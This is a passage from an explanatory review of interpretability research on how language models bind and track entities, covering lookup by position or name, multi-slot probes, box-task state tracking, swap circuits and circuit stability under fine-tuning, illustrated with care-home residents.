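These figures come from one model on one task, about musicians. The formula did about as well, at 0.92 to 0.95, on a second task and with a second model, qwen2.5-7b-it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the broader pattern, with position strong at the ends of the list and weak in the middle, in all nine models they tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine models on two tasks, but only two of the models on all ten tasks.

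### Other designs and smaller capacities

The nine models that led Gur-Arieh and colleagues to suggest a universal strategy all encode position in the same way, by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. Some newer models vary the rotation between layers or leave it out of some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the experiment on 22 models, some of each design. For each model, they divided the number of answers that followed position by the number that followed either the name or the direct pointer. This ratio was at least 0.59 in every model with uniform rotation and at most 0.53 in every model with a mixed design. Of the answers that followed any of the three mechanisms, 65 per cent followed position in Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

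The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models, trained by other researchers, that differed only in the design of their attention layers. In the standard design, where every layer attends to the whole text and uses the rotation, the ratio was 0.30. Limiting every other layer to a short stretch of text raised it to 0.40. Also removing the rotation from the remaining layers lowered it to 0.14. A model with both changes was better than the standard design at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at telling apart items with similar keys. In a care home, such a model might be more likely to confuse Mrs Webber with Mrs Weber.

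High accuracy on long lists isn't universal either. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a preprint from a small company, tested 30 open models on lists of entities and their tasks, followed by filler and a question. It measured the list length at which each model's recall fell below the midpoint between chance and its score for a single pair. In the older Pythia family this happened at three to six pairs, even for a model with 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24 pairs, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B reached only 16. A developer with forty residents would therefore have to test her own model with that many.

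### Two people at one full stop

So far each token has carried information about one person and one clause. Bogdan and Lindsey (*Slot Machines*, 2026) asked whether a model can represent two people at the same token. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the activations at the second full stop might encode both Bob's coolness and Alice's height. An ordinary probe could miss this because it learns one direction for "tall", while the model may encode "the person described now is tall" and "the previous person was tall" along different directions.

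Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe with several *slots*, each with its own directions for the same traits. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each prompt describes eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every character has one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, which the sentences imply without naming. They recorded the residual stream at layer 45 of 64 for all 32 full stops. At each full stop, the probe has to predict the trait of every character introduced so far.

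It does this in three steps. For character *e* at full stop *t*, where the activation is *h*<sub>t</sub>, a *router* first decides how much weight to give each slot:

α<sub>e,t</sub> = softmax(*R*<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>t</sub>)

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each slot *k* then gives every trait a score:

*z*<sub>k,t</sub> = *W*<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>t</sub>

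Finally, the probe adds up the slots' scores using the router's weights and turns the result into probabilities:

*p*<sub>e,t</sub> = softmax(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>e,t,k</sub> *z*<sub>k,t</sub>)

All characters share the slots (*W*<sub>k</sub>), but each character has its own router (*R*<sub>e</sub>). Training adjusts the slots and routers together, without specifying what any slot is for.

A made-up example with two slots and two traits shows how one activation can give two answers. Mark's description follows George's, and the probe is applied to the activation at a full stop in Mark's. The first slot gives "patient" a score of 1 and "brave" a score of 6. The second gives "patient" 5 and "brave" 0. George's router puts weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the two slots, so his total for "patient" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, and his total for "brave" is 0.6. Mark's router reverses the weights, giving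 1.4 for "patient" and 5.4 for "brave". The probe therefore assigns a probability of 98 per cent to George being patient and to Mark being brave.

With real activations, the probe identified a character's trait almost perfectly at that character's own full stops and did well on the character just before. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable deep into the text. Over all characters and full stops, a one-slot probe was right 29.7 per cent of the time, a two-slot probe 47.0 per cent and a four-slot probe 56.3 per cent. Guessing among 15 traits would be right about 7 per cent of the time.

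One slot, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the *current-entity slot*, specialised in whichever character the text was describing. Another, the *prior-entity slot*, specialised in the character described just before. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so they read from nearly unrelated directions.

The model seems to re-encode information when it passes it from the current-entity slot to the prior-entity slot, rather than simply rotating it. A rotation changes every direction but keeps the relations between them, so if "patient" lay close to "calm" in one slot, it would lie equally close in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey measured how similar each pair of traits was within each slot and compared the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.34, whereas a pure rotation would give 1.

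Both slots appeared again in conversations in which the user and the model took turns describing characters. One slot was for the current character and the other for the previous one, regardless of whether the user or the model was describing them. Extra slots also improved the probe in a much smaller Qwen model and in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, although the slots for characters further back differed between models.

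### Which questions use which slot

A probe could read the prior-entity slot even if the model didn't use it, so Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model does. They used shorter lists, which give each of six people one trait in a three-word sentence. In their example, the people are Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, in that order; Alice is tall and Bob is cool. They changed the activations either at a person's own tokens or at the next person's tokens.

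| Question | Change at the person's own tokens | Change at the next person's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Clear effect |
| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | Unclear | Clear effect |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Clear effect | Virtually none |
| What is the tall person's name? | Clear effect | None |

For the first question, they wrote a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from this list into the original. Alice still came just before Bob in the original list, but the model now tended to answer "David". It had apparently been searching for the place where the previous person was Alice.

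For the question about opposites, Bogdan and Lindsey built a direction for each trait by averaging the activations at all trait words that followed a person with that trait. They did not copy activations, because a copy might already contain the model's conclusion that two people clash. At Bob's word "cool", they subtracted the direction for "the previous person is tall" and added the one for "the previous person is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. The effect appeared when they changed the input to the MLP layers but not when they changed the keys and values that attention uses, so the MLP layers probably make the comparison. At Alice's own tokens, changes either way made "yes" more likely, which suggests that these changes merely disrupted the model.

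The last two questions show the limits of the prior-entity slot. Alice's height is readable at Bob's tokens, but changing it there has no effect on whether the model says that someone is tall or on whom it names. For these questions, the model uses the information at Alice's own tokens.

This refines the distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that a model uses. The model uses the same information for some questions and not for others, so information may still affect the answer to one question even if intervening on it has no effect on another. An auditor who wants to know whether a record of Mrs Okafor's illness influences an AI would have to try several kinds of question.

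### "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food"

A model can handle most sentences without storing two full bindings at one token. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for exceptions and came up with this example: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." A human reader can work out that Bob prepares drinks. But the word "food" comes after both people and both verbs, so a model would most naturally record who does what with the food at that word or at the full stop after it.

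Most of the models tested did badly, including large ones such as Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even a score of 75 per cent would not show that a model had understood the sentences, because a model that stored only one of the two bindings at each object could answer half the questions correctly and guess the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable Anthropic and Google models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

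Two controls suggest that the shared word is the problem. When each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were almost perfect. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where they can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

The researchers tested only the newer models' answers, so how these models succeed is unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey offer three guesses. A model might combine "Alice" and "prepares" into a single vector and do the same with "Bob" and "consumes", so that both vectors fit at "food". It might keep Alice and her verb in one slot and Bob and his in another. Or it might avoid the difficulty by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. All the models had to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing first could split the sentence into simple ones, so the weakness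 may be less serious in practice.

### No single direction for a person

These experiments make it unlikely that a developer could find one direction in the activations that stands for Mrs Okafor throughout a report. The model encodes her frailty along one direction in her own sentences and along a nearly unrelated one in the next sentences, which are about Mr Lindqvist. To answer a question, it may look her up by her place in the list, her name or a direct pointer, depending on how many residents the report describes, where she comes among them and what the question asks for. In the grid that Dai and colleagues found, the label also depends on the relation, so her birthplace and her present home have different cells.

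A monitor that ignored this could easily blame or protect the wrong person. If it found "frail" in the activations at Mr Lindqvist's sentence, the frailty might be Mrs Okafor's. Bogdan and Lindsey similarly warn that researchers would mislabel a sparse autoencoder feature that describes the previous person, because they usually label a feature by looking at the text around the tokens where it is active.

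Unlike a binding ID, the name used by the lexical mechanism can stay the same from one text to the next. Mrs Okafor's place in the list may change between Monday's report and Tuesday's, but a model that searches by name can find her in both. This depends on nobody else having her name. Every name was different in the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. If a text has two Carols, as in Feng and Steinhardt's test, a search for the name alone would lead to both.

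## How models keep up when facts change within a text

In the passages described so far, a fact stayed true once stated, but reports from a real care home record changes. Mrs Okafor moves from room 4 to room 9, Mr Lindqvist takes over room 4, and somebody else goes home. A human reader might keep a mental file on each resident and update it line by line. If models did the same, the file would be a good candidate for a pointer that lasts while a person's properties change.

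The evidence so far suggests that models mostly combine the original facts with later changes when asked a question, rather than updating the facts as they read. The models researchers have examined leave the original facts in place and mark each change at the sentence that describes it.

### The box task

Most of this evidence comes from texts about boxes. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced a task in which a text lists the contents of several boxes and describes some changes, and the model then has to give the contents of one box. The table follows one of their examples.

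| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | book | apple | brain | – |
| Move the book into Box 2. | – | apple, book | brain | – |
| Put the bell into Box 4. | – | apple, book | brain, bell | – |
| Move the bell and the brain into Box 5. | – | apple, book | – | bell, brain |

The prompt ends with "Box 2 contains", and the model should continue with the apple and the book. The full task has seven boxes, up to three objects in each and up to twelve changes. An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

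The box task is deliberately artificial, to avoid wording that gives away the answer. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes on models that read about liquids in seven beakers, and the probes got about 75 per cent of the beakers right. Kim and Schuster found that most of these beakers had either not changed or ended up empty, and an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show that a beaker is empty. In the other 12.4 per cent of cases, where the answer depended on combining the opening description with later changes, the probe was right only 3.1 per cent of the time.

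Of the models Kim and Schuster tested, only those in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series could track changes. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on a lot of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the difference, since writing a correct program requires tracking the values of its variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this idea on pairs of open models in which one model had extra training on code. The code clearly helped the larger Llama 2 models and a DeepSeek model, but hardly helped two others with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help.

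More recent work makes both code and size look less essential. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short stories. In one, for example, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to a drawer. They tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to a continuation with the bookmark in the right place than to one with it in the wrong place, and gave people a similar choice. People were right 79 per cent of the time and did worse as the stories involved more objects and moves. A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters reached the human level, and two models with about 70 billion were almost perfect.

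But choosing between two continuations is far easier than listing the contents of a box. When the Pythia models had to produce the location themselves, they did no better than chance. The training data of the models in the study also included some code, so the study can't show whether training on code is necessary.

### Looking for a running record

These scores don't show how a model reaches its answers. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside several models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code. In one prompt, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Then a watch goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", so the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

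The researchers trained three sets of probes on the residual stream at the final "the". Each set had one probe for each of the 100 objects that could appear in the texts. The correct outputs for four of these objects are:

| Probe | Question it answers | Watch | Clock | Jar | Hat (not in the text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box is it in? | Box 1 | Box 2 | none | none |
| Local | Is it in the box in question? | yes | no | no | no |
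| Mention | Does the text mention it? | yes | yes | yes | no |

The global probes should work if the model kept a running record of every box, because the record would include the clock's location whatever the question was. If the model gathered only information about Box 1, the local probes should work and the global ones should fail. The mention probes are a baseline, because if they failed too, the activations might contain nothing readable about the objects.

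In CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects that the text mentions, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes were also accurate, so some information about the other objects was present, but it wasn't sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

This alone doesn't rule out a record somewhere else, since a model doesn't need the whole list at the last word to answer about Box 1. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained probes at the box number in each sentence that described a change, to test whether the model had worked out that box's contents by then. These probes were 88 per cent accurate, but only because the right answer was nearly always "no". They found 29 per cent of the objects that were in the box, and only 13 per cent of the objects they predicted were in the box were actually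 there. For the local probes at the final "the", the two figures were 63 and 57 per cent. The model seems to work out a box's contents mostly after the question, although it could have a record in a form that a simple probe can't read.

Once the model knows the question, it apparently gathers all the relevant changes at once rather than working through them in order. If it went from the peach alone to the peach and the watch, and then added the apple, probes for the box's earlier contents should succeed at earlier layers than probes for its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order. Small transformers that other researchers trained specially to follow rearrangements do build up the result layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't need to do this with the box texts, because those texts name the object at every change.

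CodeLlama-13B is poor at tracking changes to a box's contents. With no examples in the prompt, it gave the full correct answer in only 13 per cent of cases after one change to the box, even when boxes that ended up empty were excluded. Llama-3.1-70B, with two examples in the prompt, was correct in 91 per cent of cases after one change but 57 per cent after seven. A model that tracked changes reliably might use a different method.

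### Removing an object by suppressing its name

The models handle an added object with much the same mechanism they use for a box whose contents never change. Removal is harder to explain. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the opening description still places the jar in Box 2, so something has to stop the model from outputting "jar".

Tang and colleagues compared the scores CodeLlama-13B gave each object with and without a sentence removing an object from a box. Adding "Remove the apple from Box 0" raised the scores of most objects but raised the apple's least, so the apple fell in the ranking. The apple also fell, though by less, when the sentence was about removing it from a different box than the one in the question.

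They then trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had left it or had never been there. In a removal sentence, the probes detected the removal at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing this information at the box number didn't change the answers, but erasing it at the object's name made the model list the removed object again. So the model uses a tag on the object's name that applies to every box, treating "Remove the jar from Box 2" roughly as "don't say 'jar'".

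The original box task can't expose the shortcut of suppressing a removed object everywhere, because each object exists only once and is nowhere else after it leaves its box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts of each of three new kinds in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the repair, they erased the tag at one layer in the cases that had failed.

| Situation | Object the model should still name | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Failures repaired (13B / 70B) |
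|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0, where it never was. | hat, in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. | pill, in Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. | peach, in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

The failures are good evidence for the tag, because the researchers predicted them from the mechanism before testing for them. The repair supports the same explanation, except in the last row. There the model also has to account for the peach going into Box 0 after its removal, and erasing a tag doesn't provide that order. Llama-3.1-70B failed so rarely in that row that its repair rate is based on only a handful of prompts. The repair is far from a practical remedy, since someone has to know beforehand which removal the model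 will misapply.

Extra training on code doesn't seem to cause this suppression. According to Tang and colleagues, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B were not trained on code, and they also suppressed objects that the text had removed from an unrelated box.

The case of the two pills matters most for reference. The model tags the word "pill" rather than one particular pill, so it tends to treat both as gone. Suppose a care home has two residents called Carol and one goes home. A model that handled people this way might leave the other Carol off the dinner list. These experiments involved only objects, so this is a guess, but a shared first name would create the same difficulty as a shared noun.

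### Redirecting the question after a swap

A swap moves things without removing any of them. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what R now contains.

The model could rewrite both bindings as soon as it reads about the swap. Or it could leave the binding IDs as they were and redirect the question. If the swapped boxes have labels *i* and *j*, a question about the box with label *k* then goes to label ρ(*k*):

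ρ(*k*) = *j* if *k* = *i*; *i* if *k* = *j*; *k* otherwise

Here R has label 0 and S has label 1. To answer a question about R, the model starts at label 0, goes to label 1 and retrieves the sock, which has had label 1 since its first mention.

Oh and Demberg's experiments favour redirection. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock reached the answer directly from where the text first mentioned it, while information about the boxes first passed through the sentence about the swap. The researchers also copied activations from a prompt with a different arrangement. Copying them at the full stop after the swap affected only the answer about the box that the original question named. Copying them at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect, whichever of the three boxes the question named. If the model had already rewritten the whole arrangement by the full stop, copying there should also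 have affected the answers about all three boxes.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. With only 38 of the model's 672 heads working normally and the rest giving their average output, the model still chose the right object 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. One group of heads selects which position in the text to attend to. When the researchers made these heads attend where they would have in a prompt that listed Box S before Box R, the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose sharply.

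Circuits of 40 to 83 heads performed the same function in three other Gemma and Llama models, but the form of the labels differed between the two families. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the label in the heads' query made them switch to the other box's place in 47 per cent of cases, and changing the keys to match mostly cancelled the effect, as one would expect if the heads compare two labels. The larger Gemma model showed this pattern only weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the query had almost no effect, changing the keys caused a switch in 36 per cent of cases, and changing both still caused one in 27 per cent. The Llama models seem to carry the label mainly in the keys.

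Oh and Demberg consider their result consistent with that of Tang and colleagues, and the two accounts differ mostly because they describe different operations. In both, the original facts stay in place and the model applies the change when it answers. A removal has to keep the model from naming something, while a swap only changes where the model should look for the answer.

The two mechanisms could differ in how well they track the order of events. Gathering all the changes in parallel makes it hard to tell which came first, as CodeLlama's trouble with the returned peach suggests. Redirection could handle a series of swaps if the model applied them one after another, but Oh and Demberg's texts each had only one relevant swap and at most one irrelevant one. A better test would be to swap R with S, then S with T, and ask about T, because the answer depends on which swap came first.

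If the same held for people, a model that read about Alice's move from France to Peru would keep France bound to her, and the later sentence would redirect questions about her country away from France. Her label could then persist through the change even though the model kept no up-to-date record of her.

### When a conversation changes what a direction means

In the box experiments, the facts change while words like "contains" and "removed" keep their meaning. A long conversation can also change how a model represents a general concept, such as whether a statement is true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each with the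 answer "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe on the activations at the answer to tell true answers from false ones.

Such a probe might only learn which answer the model is supposed to give. To prevent this, the researchers included examples from an "opposite day" prompt, which tells the model to answer everything wrongly. They then measured how well the probe separated the two kinds of answer:

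margin = Σ<sub>i</sub> [φ(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>) − φ(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)]

Here φ is the probe's score, *q*<sub>i</sub> is a question, and *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> and *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> are its true and false answers. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do.

The researchers replayed ready-made conversations to the model and measured the margin after each turn. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 95 per cent after either conversation. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness,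 and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

When the model replayed an argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role rather than changing anything like a belief. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat smaller shifts, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any.

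The study covers only a few conversations, and its main probes read activations after the answer was already in the text, so they can't show that the model used this direction to choose the answer. It also tests concepts such as truth and ethics, not the identity of a person. A direction that helps to pick out Mrs Okafor might be more stable or less stable than these. A developer who monitors what an AI takes to be true of her needs both that direction and the one for truth to stay stable. After a long conversation about her health, the model might still pick out Mrs Okafor correctly while the probe marked false statements about her as true.

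### Writing the record down

The experiments on boxes and swaps examined the internals of open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters that had to answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which could supply the running record that seems to be missing from the activations. If a model writes "Mrs Okafor is now in room 9" when it reads about her move, it can answer a later question about her room by finding that stated fact, which models do well.

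Tang and colleagues give another reason why writing out steps should help. The tag at the box number, which the model could use to tell where an object is no longer present, becomes harder to read as the list of changes grows, while the cruder tag on the object's name stays readable. If the model worked in short written steps, it would never have to rely on the better tag for long. They also cite theoretical work showing that a fixed number of layers limits a model's ability to track a long series of changes, and that written steps ease this limit.

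They didn't test step-by-step reasoning. The closest they came was prompting models to list the contents of all seven boxes instead of one. After two changes to a box, this raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy from 12 to 38 per cent, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 74 to 79 per cent. After seven changes, the larger model did slightly worse with this prompt. The list gives only the final contents, so the model still has to work out every change to a box before it writes anything about it.

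If the model kept a written record, the line that puts Mrs Okafor in room 4 would stay in the text after she had moved, so the model would have to find the latest line about her. An error in one line could also carry over into the next. But the developer could read the record and correct it, which is much easier than correcting activations.

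## Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

The experiments so far varied the text but kept the weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer with forty residents might train her model on arithmetic to reduce mistakes in the care home's accounts, and she would want to know whether it can still tell the residents apart afterwards. The labels from earlier reports are gone in any case, but the mechanism that attaches and reads labels is in the weights, so training could leave it unchanged, improve it or break it.

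Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. (Nikhil Prakash also led the later study of lookbacks.) The models they studied date from 2023 and are small and weak by current standards, but few other studies have traced the same mechanism in a model before and after further training.

### Four versions of one model

The task is a simple form of the box task, with seven boxes whose contents never change. A prompt might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end with "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the description and after it in the question, so the model can't answer by finding the same text earlier in the prompt and continuing it. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

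Prakash and colleagues compared four models:

- LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights.
- Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B with further training on conversations that chatbot users had shared.
- Goat-7B, which is LLaMA-7B with further training on computer-generated arithmetic. Its developers used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them.
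- FLoat-7B, which the researchers made themselves by training LLaMA-7B on the same arithmetic without LoRA, so that all the weights could change.

Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic data that had nothing to do with boxes, gave the right object 82 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for LLaMA. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mathematics in other models, so developers can't count on this improvement. In Goat and FLoat, the training had either built a better mechanism or improved the old one.

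### Following one question through LLaMA

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and the researchers wanted to find the few that matter for this task. *Path patching* changes only what one chosen component receives from another, so it can show which later parts of the model depend on a given head. Swapping the head's whole output would not show this, because it would affect everything the model computed afterwards.

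The model first reads the original prompt and then a second prompt with different boxes, objects and question. In a third run, on the original prompt again, one head's message to one other head comes from the second prompt. The score for that path is

(*p*<sub>patch</sub> − *p*<sub>orig</sub>) / *p*<sub>orig</sub>

where *p* is the probability of the right object. If the wrong message lowers the probability of "apple" from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. Prakash and colleagues began at the output, found the heads with the strongest direct effect on it, then looked for the heads that most affected those, and so on back towards the start of the text. They lettered the groups in the order they found them, so the information flows from D to A.

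For the question about Box F, it travels like this:

1. **Group D** (5 heads) works at the first "F", in "The apple is in Box F". These heads gather information about their own clause.
2. **Group C** (20 heads) works at the second "F", in the question. These heads look back at the first "F" and copy what group D left there.
3. **Group B** (7 heads) works at the last word, "the", and copies group C's output from the "F" just before.
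4. **Group A** (40 heads) also works at the last word. Group B's output determines what these heads search for. The best match is the token "apple", and they copy the object from there to the output.

The first three groups only prepare the search. They do not pass along the word "apple", which the model retrieves directly from where it appears in the text.

Path patching ranks the heads but provides no cutoff, so Prakash and colleagues kept the top 90 and then removed those that added less than 1 per cent to performance, which left 72. (A head that works at two positions counts twice, and one head belongs to three groups.) To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and left the MLP layers unchanged. LLaMA's accuracy stayed at 0.66.

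### The same heads after training

The researchers then ran exactly the same 72 heads in the three fine-tuned models, without adjusting the selection.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, LLaMA's circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
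| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 0.01. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone did better than the full LLaMA model, so these heads, or the MLP layers that work with them, had improved at the task. But about ten percentage points of each fine-tuned model's accuracy came from other parts of the model.

To find out where, Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and in FLoat. Each search found 175 heads in the same four groups. They describe these larger circuits as approximately containing the original one, which slightly overstates the overlap, since each includes 54 of the original 72 heads. Most of the missing heads were in group A, which retrieves the object and kept 27 of its 40 heads. The other three groups, which locate the object, were more stable, together keeping 27 of 32.

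The paper concludes that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. Two facts make me-too heads that were there all along a serious alternative.

Such heads would have had the same function in LLaMA before the training, and the search there may have left them out. Before pruning, the researchers kept 200 heads from the ranking in Goat and FLoat but only 90 in LLaMA, so part of the difference in size comes from the cut-off they chose. When they ran LLaMA with only the 175 heads identified in Goat, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. The extra heads were apparently useful before the arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of LLaMA's remaining heads push it towards wrong answers.

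The circuits are also incomplete. With group A removed, LLaMA's circuit fails entirely, but the full model is still right 19 per cent of the time. FLoat without its own group A is still right 51 per cent of the time. Other heads must be able to do some of group A's work, so the table shows that the main circuit survived fine-tuning, but not how fine-tuning affected those other heads.

### What passes along the circuit

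After fine-tuning, the same heads could do a different job, such as passing on a box's place in the list instead of its letter. To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote pairs of passages for which the two possibilities predict different answers. In a shortened version of one pair, the original passage has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z. The model has to say what is in Box X, so the right answer is "document". The second passage has a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The experimenters copy the output of some heads from the run on the second passage into the run on the original.

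| What the heads pass on | Box in the second passage's question | Predicted answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | B | cup | Box B holds the cup in the second passage. |
| The label | Y | pot | Box Y holds the pot in the original. |
| The position | C | cross | Box C comes third, and the cross is third in the original. |

Several heads may have to change together before the answer does, and there are far too many combinations to try one by one. *Desiderata-based component masking*, a method from 2023, finds a combination by training. Each head gets a number *W* in a mask, where 1 means "leave alone" and 0 means "copy from the second passage". Training adjusts the mask to minimise

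−(score of the predicted answer) + 0.01 × Σ(1 − *W*)

The first term rewards the predicted answer. The second adds a small penalty for every copied head, so the heads that remain in the set are the ones that contribute most to the answer.

In LLaMA, all 40 heads of group A passed on the object. Five of the seven heads in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C passed on the position. The five heads of group D fitted none of the three descriptions, and their exact job is still unknown. When the researchers copied the outputs of the same heads in Vicuna, Goat and FLoat, they found that each group did the same job as in LLaMA. After fine-tuning, group A was better at fetching the right object, by as much as 20 per cent in Goat.

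"Position" here again seems to mean order of mention. Copying group B's heads gave the predicted answer 34 to 35 per cent of the time when filler text came before or after the list, but only 25 per cent when an extra clause at the start of the list shifted the count by one. The rate fell to 18 per cent with a second passage in which the object was *not* in the box, so these heads seem to carry some information about the relation as well as the count. All these rates are low, and Prakash and colleagues say they have not fully characterised the information the heads carry.

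### Copying activations from one model into another

In the last experiment, Prakash and colleagues tested which step fine-tuning had improved. Using *cross-model activation patching*, they gave LLaMA and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and copied the output of chosen heads in the fine-tuned model to the same heads in LLaMA. They did this separately with Goat and FLoat. Copying group A's output raised LLaMA's accuracy from 0.66 to about 0.82, the level of the fine-tuned models. Copying group B's output also raised it substantially.

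This could only work if the two models shared a code. In a made-up example, group B outputs two numbers, and in LLaMA (1, 0) means "first object" and (0, 1) means "second object". Group A compares this output with a key at each object, (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second, by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If Goat outputs (0, 1.5) for "second object", LLaMA's group A gives the first object a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.5, so it selects the right one more strongly than before. If training had instead changed Goat's code so that (1.5, 0) meant "second object", LLaMA would have retrieved the wrong object, even though Goat could still have answered correctly because its own group A would have changed too.

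Group B's result is more informative than Group A's. Group A's output already contains the object and acts directly on the model's answer, so copying it into LLaMA comes close to supplying the answer. Group A's result shows that the two models represent the word "apple" similarly, which is unsurprising because one was fine-tuned from the other. Group B's output contains a position, which LLaMA's own heads had to use to find the object.

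### Facts, truth and refusal

Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and they say that more tasks and models are needed to tell whether such stability is typical. Later studies have compared models before and after training in other ways, but most did not look at binding.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied where models process facts. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model whether each was true. They then copied one activation at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far each copy pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The results map which layers and tokens affect the answer. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version correlated at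 0.98 or higher.

The maps are coarse, however. They show effects by layer and token rather than by neuron, and the researchers set the weaker half of the range of effects to zero before comparing the maps. The two models still differed by up to 0.5 at individual points, on a scale from 0 to 1.

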